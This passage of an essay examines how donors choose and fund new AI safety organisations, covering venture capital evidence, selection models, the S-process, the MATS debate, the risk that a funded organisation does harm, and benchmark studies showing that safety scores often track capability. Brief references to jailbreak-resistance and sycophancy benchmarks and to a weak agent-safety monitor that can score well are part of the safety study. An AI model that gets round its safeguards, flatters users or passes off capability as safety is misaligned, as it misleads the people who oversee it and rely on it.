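Venture capital also has an impressive record. Kortum and Lerner, in *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, found that more venture money in an industry led to more patents. In their working paper, venture capital equaled less than 3% of industry spending on research and development but accounted for about 15% of industry's innovations. They lowered the second figure to about 8% when they published the work in 2000, still well above venture capital's share of the spending. They found a similar pattern with other measures of innovation in a sample of 530 firms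 with and without venture backing.

Patents are a sensible measure for investors because they let a company stop others from using its inventions. They are mostly the wrong measure for alignment, since a safety method does the most good when every developer can use it. The study does show that startups can be very good at invention, which is encouraging for companies like TamperSec that can sell what they invent.

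The record is also uneven across technologies. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, worried that only a very narrow band of innovations meets venture investors' requirements. A venture fund normally has to return its investors' money within about ten years, so it prefers ideas that can be tested quickly with a small sum, such as software for restaurants. New energy sources and materials fit the model badly because they may need many years and large sums before anyone knows whether they work. Lerner and Nanda also worried that relatively few investors decide where a large part of the money goes, which makes unfashionable ideas less likely to find a backer.

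This comparison applies well to alignment because it depends on how long investors have to wait to learn whether an idea works. They may have to wait longer in alignment than in energy, where a test can show whether a new battery holds its charge.

Biotechnology is the best-known attempt to do uncertain science in startups. In *Can Science Be a Business?* (2006), Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School found that the revenues of publicly traded biotechnology companies grew enormously between 1975 and 2004, but their combined profits stayed close to zero. Without Amgen, the largest and most profitable company, the industry lost money. Pisano blamed a structure copied from Silicon Valley. Drug discovery needs people from many sciences to combine what they know over a decade or more, but the small companies had short-term funding and kept their knowledge to themselves.

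Poor returns matter less to a donor than to an investor. Biotechnology produced important medicines in those years, and a donor who wanted cures could be happy with an industry that only broke even. So Pisano's figures give reason to doubt that private investors will pay for alignment research indefinitely, but they don't show that startups do bad science. His point about scattered knowledge applies more directly, at least to safety companies that keep their methods secret.

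In another way, the comparison is too favorable to the founder model. A biotechnology company has to test its drug in patients, and a regulator can refuse to approve it. The trials are slow and expensive, but they keep most drugs that don't work off the market. A safety company faces no comparable test of whether its product would work on a much more capable system.

Some scientists have set up focused research organisations, which have a startup's team and deadline but no customers. Adam Marblestone, who leads a non-profit that launches them, described them in Clearer Thinking's *Science is learning from start-ups* (2023). Each is a non-profit team of 20 to 30 people that spends five to seven years, and low tens of millions of dollars, building one tool or dataset for other scientists. One of them, E11 Bio, is developing a faster and cheaper way to map the circuits of the brain, starting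 with mice. Its team spent most of a year dividing the task into parts, such as how to label the neurons and which microscopes to use, and it has to meet a set of milestones about halfway through the project. The milestones partly replace a market test, because the funder can see from a missed one that something is wrong. But a team can only set milestones for a goal it can already describe, and Marblestone accepts that much of science doesn't suit this approach. Such an organisation could build a large public collection of misbehaving AI models for other researchers to study, but it couldn't sensibly set out to discover what it means for a model to have a goal, because nobody would know whom to hire or what the team should have achieved after two years.

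### If there is no time

A reader who accepts all this may still think alignment researchers don't have time to go slowly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Every author now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading developer.

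A five-year appointment that starts in January 2027 would end in January 2032, four years after that date. Chemists took half a century to agree on the formula for water. Kidd also thinks the field has to grow to have any chance of solving alignment in time, and accepts that some people will do counterproductive work as a result.

Supporters of slower work can reply that working quickly doesn't help if the problem is the wrong one. If current methods are bound to fail on superintelligence, a group that perfects them by 2027 will be no closer to safety than one that never started.

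That is true if the problem is the wrong one, but founders have to act before they know whether it is. Imagine a group whose current agenda has a 10% chance of being right and an 80% chance of being finished in time, which gives it an 8% chance of success. Suppose the group could double its chance of having the right agenda to 20% by first searching for a better one for six months. If the delay cuts its chance of finishing to 60%, its overall chance of success rises to 12%, and the search is worthwhile. If time is so short that the delay cuts its chance of finishing to 20%, its overall chance falls to 4%, and the group should start on its current agenda at once.

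Short timelines therefore weaken the case for slow work, especially for the longest projects. They weaken it less if the forecasters are wrong, and the forecasters' own range leaves a 35% to 65% chance that AI will not beat the experts at nearly everything before 2028. The answer about haste also omits one use of quick work, which is to improve control of the next few generations of AI. That might prevent a disaster while people, or the systems themselves, look for a more lasting solution.

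Many people now hope that AI will do this slower research too, but AFFINE's organisers expect it to remain weaker at problems that nobody has framed yet, because developers find it harder to reward good work there. People also find it very hard to evaluate intellectual work that they couldn't do themselves. The organisers agree that models are getting very good at well-specified problems with a clear check on the answer, such as programming and technical mathematics. They quote the alignment theorist Abram Demski, one of the seminar's mentors, who felt that a recent Claude model had passed a tipping point and let him keep making progress. On this view, a field full of people who can run experiments will have plenty of help from AI but too few people who can decide what the AI should work on.

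The first prediction may not hold for long, since AI has often progressed faster than forecast in recent years. The point about evaluation is harder to dismiss. If an AI system proposes a new theory of what goals are, someone has to judge whether it is good. People who have spent time on the question will probably be best able to do that, so they would be useful even if AI made the discovery.

Training some of them need not take long or use many people. AFFINE's seminar took thirty people for one month. That is two and a half person-years, about a fifth of what a research group of twelve works in a year. Even someone who expects the AI Futures Project to be right could spare that much time. It is harder to know what the month achieved. Participants gave it 8.6 out of 10 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, but the organisers wrote that such numbers don't matter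 and that they had no way to measure whether people had learned to think more freely.

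## Choosing among many founders when quality is hard to observe

Kidd uses venture investors' portfolio argument to support funding many cheap attempts. The argument works for investors because they can usually recognise a success in time to put more money into it, and because they lose at most what they invested when an attempt fails. Alignment donors can't assume that either condition holds.

### More founders or better judges

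A simple model shows how much a donor gains from having more founders to choose from. Suppose the quality of new organisations follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), so most are close to average and very good ones are rare. The donor can't see quality directly and has to choose using a score, which is also normally distributed. The correlation between score and quality, r, is 1 if the score predicts quality perfectly and 0 if it is useless.

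The donor backs the organisation with the highest score. Among 100 organisations, the highest score is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. (About two-thirds of organisations lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) But a very high score usually owes something to luck, so the organisation's expected quality is only r times as far above the mean:

expected quality = r × expected highest score among n organisations

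With r = 0.2, this comes to 0.2 × 2.51, or about 0.5 standard deviations. An organisation at that level is better than roughly 69% of the others, far from the best of a hundred. The table gives results for other values.

| Founders to choose from | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (highest score about 2.51) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 (highest score about 3.24) | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1.30 |

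If r stays at 0.2, having ten times as many founders improves the donor's choice from 0.50 to 0.65. Doubling r to 0.4 with the same number of founders improves it to 1.00. With r still at 0.2, the donor would need about two million founders to reach 1.00.

More applications can even make the choice worse. If the donor's staff doesn't grow, each application gets less attention and r probably falls. A fall from 0.2 to 0.15 would leave the donor slightly worse off with 1,000 founders than with 100.

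The model understates the portfolio argument in one way, because a portfolio donor backs many organisations. If r is 0.2 and the donor backs the 20 highest-scoring organisations out of 100, the best organisation has a little over a one-in-three chance of being among them, compared with one in five if the 20 were picked at random. If the best organisation is worth more than all the others together, as investors often find, even a score that predicts quality poorly is useful.

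The model also leaves out learning. The donor chooses only once, whereas an investor can give a company a little money, watch it for a year and then decide whether to give it more.

### How well experts predict success

Venture investors judge new organisations for a living, but their initial assessments are poor guides to success. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compares the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested with the eventual returns. The firm had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The correlation was 0.1, and the scores of the biggest winners were statistically no different from those of the failures. For a sample of angel investors, who back very young companies, the correlation was even lower.

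Scientists who review grant proposals do little better once the weak proposals have been removed. Panels at the National Institutes of Health give each proposal a percentile score, where 0 is the best. Two economists studied more than 130,000 grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that grants with better scores tended to produce more publications and citations. Scores one standard deviation worse were associated with about 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar records.

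*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better because the agency now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, someone relying on the scores would pick the more cited one 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

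These results understate the judges' skill. The venture firm's scores cover only companies it chose to back, and the agency's cover only proposals its panels had rated in the top fifth, so neither correlation reflects how well the judges removed the weakest candidates. In the model above, a correlation of 0.2 among all applicants would shrink to just under 0.1 among the best-scoring fifth, which is close to what both studies found. So 0.2 is a reasonable guess for experts in an established field. It is probably optimistic for alignment, where experts agree less about what good work looks like and have fewer past results to learn from.

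Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since they show how much attention a paper received, not whether it was right. Predicting the quality of alignment research is harder for a donor than predicting citations.

Fang and colleagues concluded that if reviewers can tell sound proposals from flawed ones but can't rank the sound ones, they could pick out the top 20% and hold a lottery among them. *Research Funding*, which argues for a modified lottery, called the evidence against the present system powerful. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one type of grant.

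A lottery would suit a portfolio donor in some ways, because it saves reviewers time and gives an unfamiliar idea that reaches the draw the same chance as a fashionable one. But reviewers still have to decide which proposals enter the draw, and in alignment they disagree about that too. Jeremy, who thought most of the mentors at MATS were working on useless problems, would have admitted a very different set of proposals than Kidd's committee would have.

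### Small first grants and second looks

Investors are bad at picking winners, so they rely heavily on being able to stop funding companies that do badly. Kerr and colleagues looked at American companies that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but these produced about half of all returns. A venture firm makes its money by investing a small amount first, cutting off the failures early and investing much more in the companies that do well.

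Kerr and colleagues explain why this works with an example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. On average it loses $10, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose one project in ten passes an early test, and those that pass have a 10% chance of success. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after its costs, so an investor should be willing to pay up to $89 for the test. If the test costs less than that, the project is worth pursuing, even though its overall chance of success is still 1%.

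Even a much weaker test would be worth up to $45 if half of all projects passed and passing raised the chance of success only from 1% to 2%. But if good and bad projects pass equally often, the test is worth nothing, even when the results look encouraging.

An alignment donor can apply this by giving a new group enough money for a year. By then, the donor will know whether the founders can hire people, finish an experiment and spend money sensibly, and whether other researchers can reproduce their results. Many new groups fail for reasons like these, so the donor's second funding decision should be much better than the first.

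The donor learns less from the year about whether the group chose the right direction. The three graduates with the lie detector would have passed their review easily, unless their donor had known which further experiment to ask for. So small first grants protect donors much better against incompetent teams than against competent teams with a mistaken idea.

Judgement matters in venture capital at this stage too. Kerr and colleagues point out that a handful of investors usually decide whether a startup continues, long before it competes for many customers. These investors can also make mistakes or follow fashion, and nobody finds out what the companies they closed would have achieved. But between funding rounds, they can watch people try the product, and alignment donors usually have no evidence as good as that.

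Frequent reviews may also discourage exploratory research, since the Howard Hughes scientists took more chances when an early failure didn't end their funding. A donor can reduce this risk by asking at the first review how well the team works and what it has learned, and by accepting negative results. This again requires a reviewer who can tell a useful negative result from a wasted year.

### Reviewers, AI companies and forum votes

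Since alignment donors have no sales figures, they mostly rely on the opinions of experienced researchers. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* offers a little evidence about how good those opinions are, from an informal test by a senior safety researcher. The researcher listed 60 people who were junior and already cared about AI safety when the two first met, guessed how promising each had seemed on a ten-point scale, and then rated them again based on what they had done since.

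The ratings hardly changed on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, nearly half of the 5-to-8 range that contained most ratings. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher concluded that a single meeting was a bad way to identify great people. The test probably makes the first impressions look more accurate than they were, because the researcher reconstructed them years later, when knowing how people had turned out may have influenced the ratings.

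A selector might have rejected Beth Barnes, whose evaluation project became METR. Barnes had an unsuccessful research internship, never got an interview for an internship at a big technology company, and later worked at an AI developer where people discussed firing Barnes because nobody was excited about the work. As a manager, Barnes found other people just as hard to judge, even after long work trials. How quickly someone improves matters most, but it is harder to see than present skill. People's performance also depended heavily on factors such as whether they worked from the office and how much attention Barnes gave them.

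The post was meant to encourage people who had been turned down, so it features judges who were wrong. It doesn't mention the people whom everyone thought unpromising and who never succeeded. But a portfolio donor is looking for a few exceptional founders, and early judges missed the exceptional people in these examples.

Experts disagree about finished work as well. Three reviewers gave the first version of a Redwood Research paper scores of 3, 5 and 9. According to the same post, several papers were selected for prestigious talks at one machine-learning conference after the previous conference rejected them.

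Adoption by AI companies looks like a more objective signal. When a developer uses a safety method, its engineers have probably tested it on real models and found it worth the effort. This is good evidence that the method is practical and works now. But developers also adopt methods because they make a product more useful. Nearly all developers adopted training on human ratings, and researchers still disagree about whether this made advanced AI safer. A donor who looks only at adoption would also miss theoretical work and methods needed only for more capable systems.

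Forums offer quicker feedback than either, because anyone can comment on an idea within hours. The best comments can expose a serious mistake before it costs any money. Votes are less reliable. A few hours after posting a comment that criticised MATS in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Jeremy added a note saying that readers had upvoted it too much and calling it political, aggressive and without any argument.

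AI has also made writing a weaker signal. Someone in the same discussion noticed that one comment was obviously AI-written and that three detection tools had flagged it. LessWrong was already automatically checking posts, but not yet comments, for AI-written text. Habryka wants founders to show their judgement by writing in public, which is easier to fake now that a model can produce a plausible essay about alignment strategy. Selectors will therefore learn more from how founders answer objections in person.

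### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to get more out of expert judgement by using the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation) to combine several people's opinions. Habryka, who helped build the process, explained it to Chen.

Organisations apply, and several recommenders read the applications. Each recommender then lists payments in order, such as the first $200,000 to one group and the next $300,000 to another. The list has to cover a wide range of amounts because the recommenders don't know how much money they will distribute or which groups other people will fund.

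The donors then decide how much to send through each recommender. Before they commit, a computer simulation shows them how much each organisation would receive. Suppose Ann's list gives $200,000 to a control group, then $300,000 to a testing group, then $200,000 to a theory group. Ben's list gives the same $300,000 to the testing group, then $200,000 to a training programme. A donor tries sending $500,000 through Ben and $400,000 through Ann. If Ben's money goes first, it pays for the testing group and the training programme. Ann's money then skips the testing group, which is already fully funded, and pays for the control group and the theory group. If the donor finds Ann's reasoning about the theory group weak, the donor can try sending her only $200,000 and see at once that the theory group would get nothing.

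Letting the donor go last also discourages a kind of cheating. Ann might leave the testing group off her list because she expects Ben to pay for it, which would give her more influence over everything else. A donor who reads both lists can notice this and send her less money.

The model at the start of this section shows why having several recommenders could be so useful. If each recommender's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with quality, and five recommenders make independent mistakes, their average score has a correlation of 0.42 with quality. A donor would do better choosing among 100 founders with those five recommenders than among 1,000 founders with only one. But people who have read the same essays and worked in the same offices share many of their mistakes. If the correlation between any two recommenders' scores is 0.5, the average of five has a correlation of only 0.26 with quality,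 and adding more recommenders could never raise it above 0.28. So a donor should look for competent people who disagree, since a sixth recommender who thinks like the other five would add almost nothing.

The S-process's usual method lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a group that all the others would turn down. This is useful for finding unusual ideas, which seldom please a whole committee. The process also has an option that averages everyone's preferences.

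In practice, the fund has made the process harder than it needs to be. It wants every recommender to read all of the hundreds of applications. Habryka called this insane and would let recommenders specialise in the fields they know. Applicants must fill in several overlapping forms, and Chen, who has helped many groups apply, had never seen a more complicated application. This process favours people who are patient with paperwork, a trait donors may not be looking for in a founder.

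The fund runs its main round once a year, but people it calls speculation grantors can give out money sooner. The fund later evaluates their choices, which gives them a track record that most alignment donors lack. However, the evaluation is also an expert opinion, so a speculation grantor who shares the evaluators' mistakes will be rated well for them.

Habryka planned to start a rival process with a first round of about $10 million in August 2026, followed by a new round every quarter. More frequent rounds would give donors more chances to stop funding weak groups or increase strong groups' budgets, but would not by themselves give recommenders better evidence of which groups are strong.

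### Did MATS participants get better or worse?

The longest argument about selection in this field concerns MATS. It trains researchers and doesn't choose founders, but it has taken in far more people than any alignment incubator, and some of them go on to start organisations. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the 2025 application. It accepted every mentor who applied in 2022 and expected to accept 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026.

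Kidd says the programme has improved, but Habryka thinks it is "very very obvious" that the typical participant has got worse over the last few rounds. Habryka said that by the end of the programme, half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called this incorrect, based on personal experience.

Habryka's explanation resembles what economists call adverse selection. In the standard example, used-car sellers know which cars are lemons but buyers don't, so buyers offer an average price. People with good cars then refuse to sell, the average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. A training programme has a similar problem because applicants know more about their own motives and abilities than the selectors do. When places bring money and prestige, poor candidates have a strong incentive to learn what the selectors want to see. The selectors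 start to distrust the signals they used to rely on, and an honest but unusual candidate finds it harder to convince them.

This is why a falling acceptance rate can't settle the argument. In the model, the top 33% of applicants by score average 1.10 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, and the top 4.3% average 2.12. If r is 0.4 in both years, the expected quality of those accepted almost doubles, from 0.44 to 0.85. But if applicants have learned to prepare for the selection so well that r falls to 0.2, expected quality in the second year is only 0.42, slightly lower than in the first, even though the programme has become nearly eight times as selective.

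Nobody knows whether r at MATS has fallen that far, or at all. Habryka pointed out that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate, and that a rising one would have counted against it. Kidd replied that the rate was only part of the evidence. He also compared MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that the average MATS participant goes on to do much more valuable research, though other differences between the programmes could explain any such gap. Habryka didn't dispute that selecting people is better than accepting everyone. The comparison therefore supports having a filter, but doesn't show whether MATS's filter has improved since 2022.

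One person who took part in both the fourth and eighth rounds thought quality had gone down slightly. They met several very impressive people in the fourth round and fewer in the eighth, but the fourth also had more very incompetent people. Most participants in the eighth still seemed very worried about extinction, though a few appeared never to have thought about it.

This is one person's memory of two rounds, but the change it describes would matter a great deal to a portfolio donor. A stricter filter can remove some of the most exceptional people along with the weakest, if the exceptional ones have odd records. The average would rise, as Kidd says, but there would be fewer of the exceptional people on whom the portfolio argument depends.

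The decline may also have happened without applicants fooling the selectors. Another commenter suggested that the first rounds attracted people who had been interested in AI safety for years but had never had a programme to join. Once most of them had taken part, later rounds had to recruit newer people. In that case, changing the application form wouldn't restore the earlier pool of applicants.

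Kidd and Habryka could also both be right, since Kidd's evidence concerns technical skill and Habryka cares more about strategy. A programme that selects for programming skill will get better programmers but may get fewer people who have spent years thinking about extinction.

Better data would help only up to a point. MATS could copy the study of the venture firm by comparing people's application scores with what they achieved three years later. Kidd suggested a similar long-term study of results from several training programmes. But researchers would first have to decide what counts as an achievement. Kerr and colleagues could use the money a company returned. Kidd and Habryka would choose different measures, and might reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

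A field-builder in the discussion thought Habryka was too pessimistic about growth. Investment banks, consultancies and trading firms also get many applicants who have trained for their interviews, and they seem to manage. The field-builder admitted that alignment organisations get worse feedback, so they may take longer to notice someone who is good only at being selected. A trading firm can check how much money a new trader has made. This suggests that adverse selection is manageable for jobs whose results are easy to check, such as building software for researchers, but more serious for jobs like choosing a research agenda.

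### Losses larger than the stake

The portfolio argument becomes much weaker if an organisation can do harm, not just waste a donor's money. Suppose, as an illustration, that a donor funds twenty new organisations at 1 unit each. Nineteen achieve nothing and one produces benefits worth 50, so the net gain is 30. If one of the nineteen instead does harm worth 40, the net result is minus 10, even though the donor funded the same success.

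A venture investor would still be happy with the same portfolio, because if one of the companies does 40 units of damage to other people, the investor loses only the 1 unit invested in it. A donor who wants to make AI safer has to count all 40 units of damage.

One commenter on Kidd's essay argued that founders in AI safety should avoid risk, because a bad alignment organisation can make the world worse. Venture investors like founders who disagree with everyone, because their companies won't all fail for the same reason. In AI safety, though, bolder and more independent bets increase the chance of disaster as well as of great success.

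The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose several people who want only the common good can each take an action that would affect everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the action will be taken more often than is best, because one overly optimistic person is enough to take it.

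Suppose any donor can launch a project alone, and ten donors each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. With thirty donors, the chance is 96%. Adding donors would therefore make harmful projects more likely to be funded, even if the new donors were as careful as the existing ones.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. In the example, requiring a second donor to agree would reduce the chance of funding the harmful project from 65% to 26%. But it would equally reduce the chance of funding an excellent idea that only one donor in ten can appreciate. Portfolio donors want to fund such ideas, so a general rule against acting alone would block many of their best bets.

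The rule makes more sense when applied only where a mistake could do serious damage. One enthusiastic recommendation should be enough for a donor to fund a theorist for a year, because a mistake would probably cost one year's salary. But several people who don't usually think alike should have to agree before a donor funds a plan to train powerful models or to sell AI developers something that makes their systems more capable. Donors would have to judge which plans are dangerous, but this is often easier than judging which will succeed.

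A former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that even harmless-looking work can have a bad effect. One person who had seemed quite uninterested in AI safety before the workshop left an unrelated job for capabilities work at OpenAI. The recruiter had changed this person's career in only a few conversations, with little idea of what they would do with their new interest. Recruiting is attractive because it can change careers so quickly, but it is dangerous for the same reason. The recruiter also suspected that the people who are quickest to persuade may be more confused than average about strategy, which would be another form of adverse selection.

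The recruiter compared such results to drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. Another example was Fritz Haber, the chemist whose discoveries helped produce fertiliser, explosives and chemical weapons, and who may have both saved and killed millions of people. The recruiter nevertheless guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. Another commenter doubted that keeping quiet about the risks of AI would have been better. Many early attempts to help with such a confusing problem will fail, and humanity is unlikely to solve a problem that hardly anyone knows about.

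Kidd was sympathetic, and noted that people in AI safety didn't yet regard OpenAI as a pariah at the time of the workshops. Some of the companies that MATS alumni join today might become pariahs later. A selector can ask people about their plans, but can't know how the field will judge their employers in five years.

Kidd replied that founders rarely do serious harm. Kidd knew of two companies, Mechanize and Calaveras, that had grown out of AI safety and now sold training material to AI developers, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety, but was sure that there were other harmful startups. Counting only those two, a portfolio of twenty organisations would contain a harmful one about a quarter of the time. If each harmful organisation did harm worth 40, the expected loss would be about 11, and the donor's average gain would still be 19. Each would have to do harm worth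 about 112, more than twice the value of the successful organisation, to cancel the gain.

So Kidd's count is good evidence against the view that a typical new safety organisation is likely to backfire, but it is less reassuring about the largest harms. Habryka pointed out that selling training environments had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. Another participant asked whether the most important founders in AI safety weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd's list of central examples left out these companies, and Kidd agreed that founding another frontier developer could do serious harm.

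The result depends heavily on whether these companies belong in the portfolio. There are few of them, but each has probably affected the future of AI more than most of the 150 organisations put together, and people in the field disagree about whether the effect was good. Someone who thinks one of these companies has made a catastrophe much more likely could accept Kidd's figure of two in 150 and still conclude that encouraging ambitious founders has been a terrible bet.

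Small first grants offer little protection against this kind of loss. A donor can end a failing research group by not renewing its grant, but a harmful company may by then be earning enough to continue without the donor.

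## Whether commercial pressure changes the research

A safety company that earns enough to do without donors still has to please its customers and investors. Critics fear that it may therefore study problems that customers will pay to solve instead of more important ones, sell safety methods that also make AI more capable, or keep useful results private to protect its business.

If customers influence which problems a company chooses, its staffing should reflect that. Suppose a company starts with eight researchers studying deception and two building a tool that stops leaks of customer data, and two years and one funding round later the numbers have reversed. Customers are the obvious explanation, but the deception research may also have been failing. The company's internal records would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if they showed that its leaders still thought deception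 was the more important problem when they moved people off it. It would also help to compare the company with a similar non-profit that got the same disappointing results but had no customers.

Researchers can find out whether a safety method also raises capability by testing the same model with and without the method. If the method halves the number of lies the model tells and leaves its coding score unchanged, it mainly improves safety. If the coding score also rises, customers may be paying mostly for the better coding. The buyer also matters, because a leading AI developer can do much more with a gain in capability than a hospital can.

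Private results are the hardest to detect, though former employees may disclose them if no contract forbids it. Outsiders can check whether a company publishes less once it has customers, and whether it lets independent researchers test what it sells.

### When safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how easily a gain in capability can pass for a gain in safety on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models.

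The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. That sum captured about 71% of the variation in the results, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the order is identical and −100% if it is reversed. With five models, swapping the third and fourth gives 90%.

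The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
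| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
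| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could raise them by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. One example was a version of the bias test BBQ in which the text gives away the answer. Its scores had a correlation of 76.8% with capability. Its designers meant it only as a comparison for the real test, but Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety measure.

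The result also depended on how calibration was measured. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure had only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if it is no better calibrated.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the research using a benchmark is capabilities work. Scalable oversight researchers, for example, use hard science questions to test whether non-experts can reach the right answer with an AI's help. They don't have to treat the AI's own score as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods were repackaged capability research, but their correlations can't show that. Negative correlations also need careful interpretation. *How Should AI Safety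 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. That danger is real, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5's developer did worse safety work.

These figures describe models from early 2024, which were far weaker than today's. With only 26 models, chance could easily move a correlation by nearly 20 percentage points. The results above 75% are secure, but Discrim-Eval's 33.2% isn't clearly below the 40% threshold.

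Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) have since confirmed much of the pattern in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and no single underlying ability explained both results.

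Desai and colleagues also examined the bias test BBQ. In one question, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased, or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

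Businesses that buy AI agents have a similar problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time:

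F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That score beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A vendor could honestly advertise it for a monitor that can't tell the two apart at all.

Wang and colleagues found that the link with capability depended on the measure. Scores on a test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared. Small samples were also misleading. R-Judge and another safety benchmark seemed to trade off when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

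So a company could easily sell capability as safety, perhaps without realising it, and its customers would struggle to notice. But none of these studies compared companies with non-profits, so they don't show that commercial pressure makes the problem worse.

### Conjecture's change of direction

Conjecture began in late 2021 with four people and raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors. It studied interpretability and conceptual questions, and hosted Refine. In November 2022 it shifted to trying to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in human-like steps, an agenda it called cognitive emulation. Early in 2023 it began selling Verbalize, a speech transcription program. By then it had at least 22 employees.

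Later that year, two anonymous critics published a long account of Conjecture. They thought its research was poor and that it had hired too many people before finding a promising direction. They also saw no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. According to them, Conjecture had tried to raise money from effective altruist investors to become an alignment research organisation, but largely failed, so it turned more to venture capital. They estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. They feared that competitors would copy anything successful, and that Conjecture would then have to train larger models to keep up.

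Conjecture called the account "a hit piece". It said the critics had made errors, attacked strategies the company no longer followed and relied on private conversations it couldn't properly answer. It agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. It also argued that the leading developers were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it. But it declined to answer point by point, so it never explained how it would balance profit and safety.

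A commenter who defended Conjecture thought it had changed its research because it was unhappy with the speed and quality of its earlier work. The commenter also believed it had chosen investors who understood its mission, and objected that the critics hadn't asked them. Another commenter replied that it was reasonable to assume venture investors want profit until someone shows otherwise.

The need for money is a good explanation for Conjecture's transcription product, which had little to do with alignment, but a weaker one for its move to cognitive emulation, which had no obvious buyers. Conjecture's dissatisfaction with its earlier research explains that move at least as well. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change, and interpretability later attracted far more venture money at another company, Goodfire.

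Conjecture also kept the details of its new agenda private, which made the agenda hard for outsiders to judge. Its policy on hazardous information limits who may learn about research that could speed up dangerous AI. Conjecture published the policy in July 2022, before it had a product, so the motive probably wasn't commercial. But the company could still use the policy to withhold a result that was valuable to a competitor, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was safety or commercial advantage.

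### Goodfire's plan to use interpretability in training

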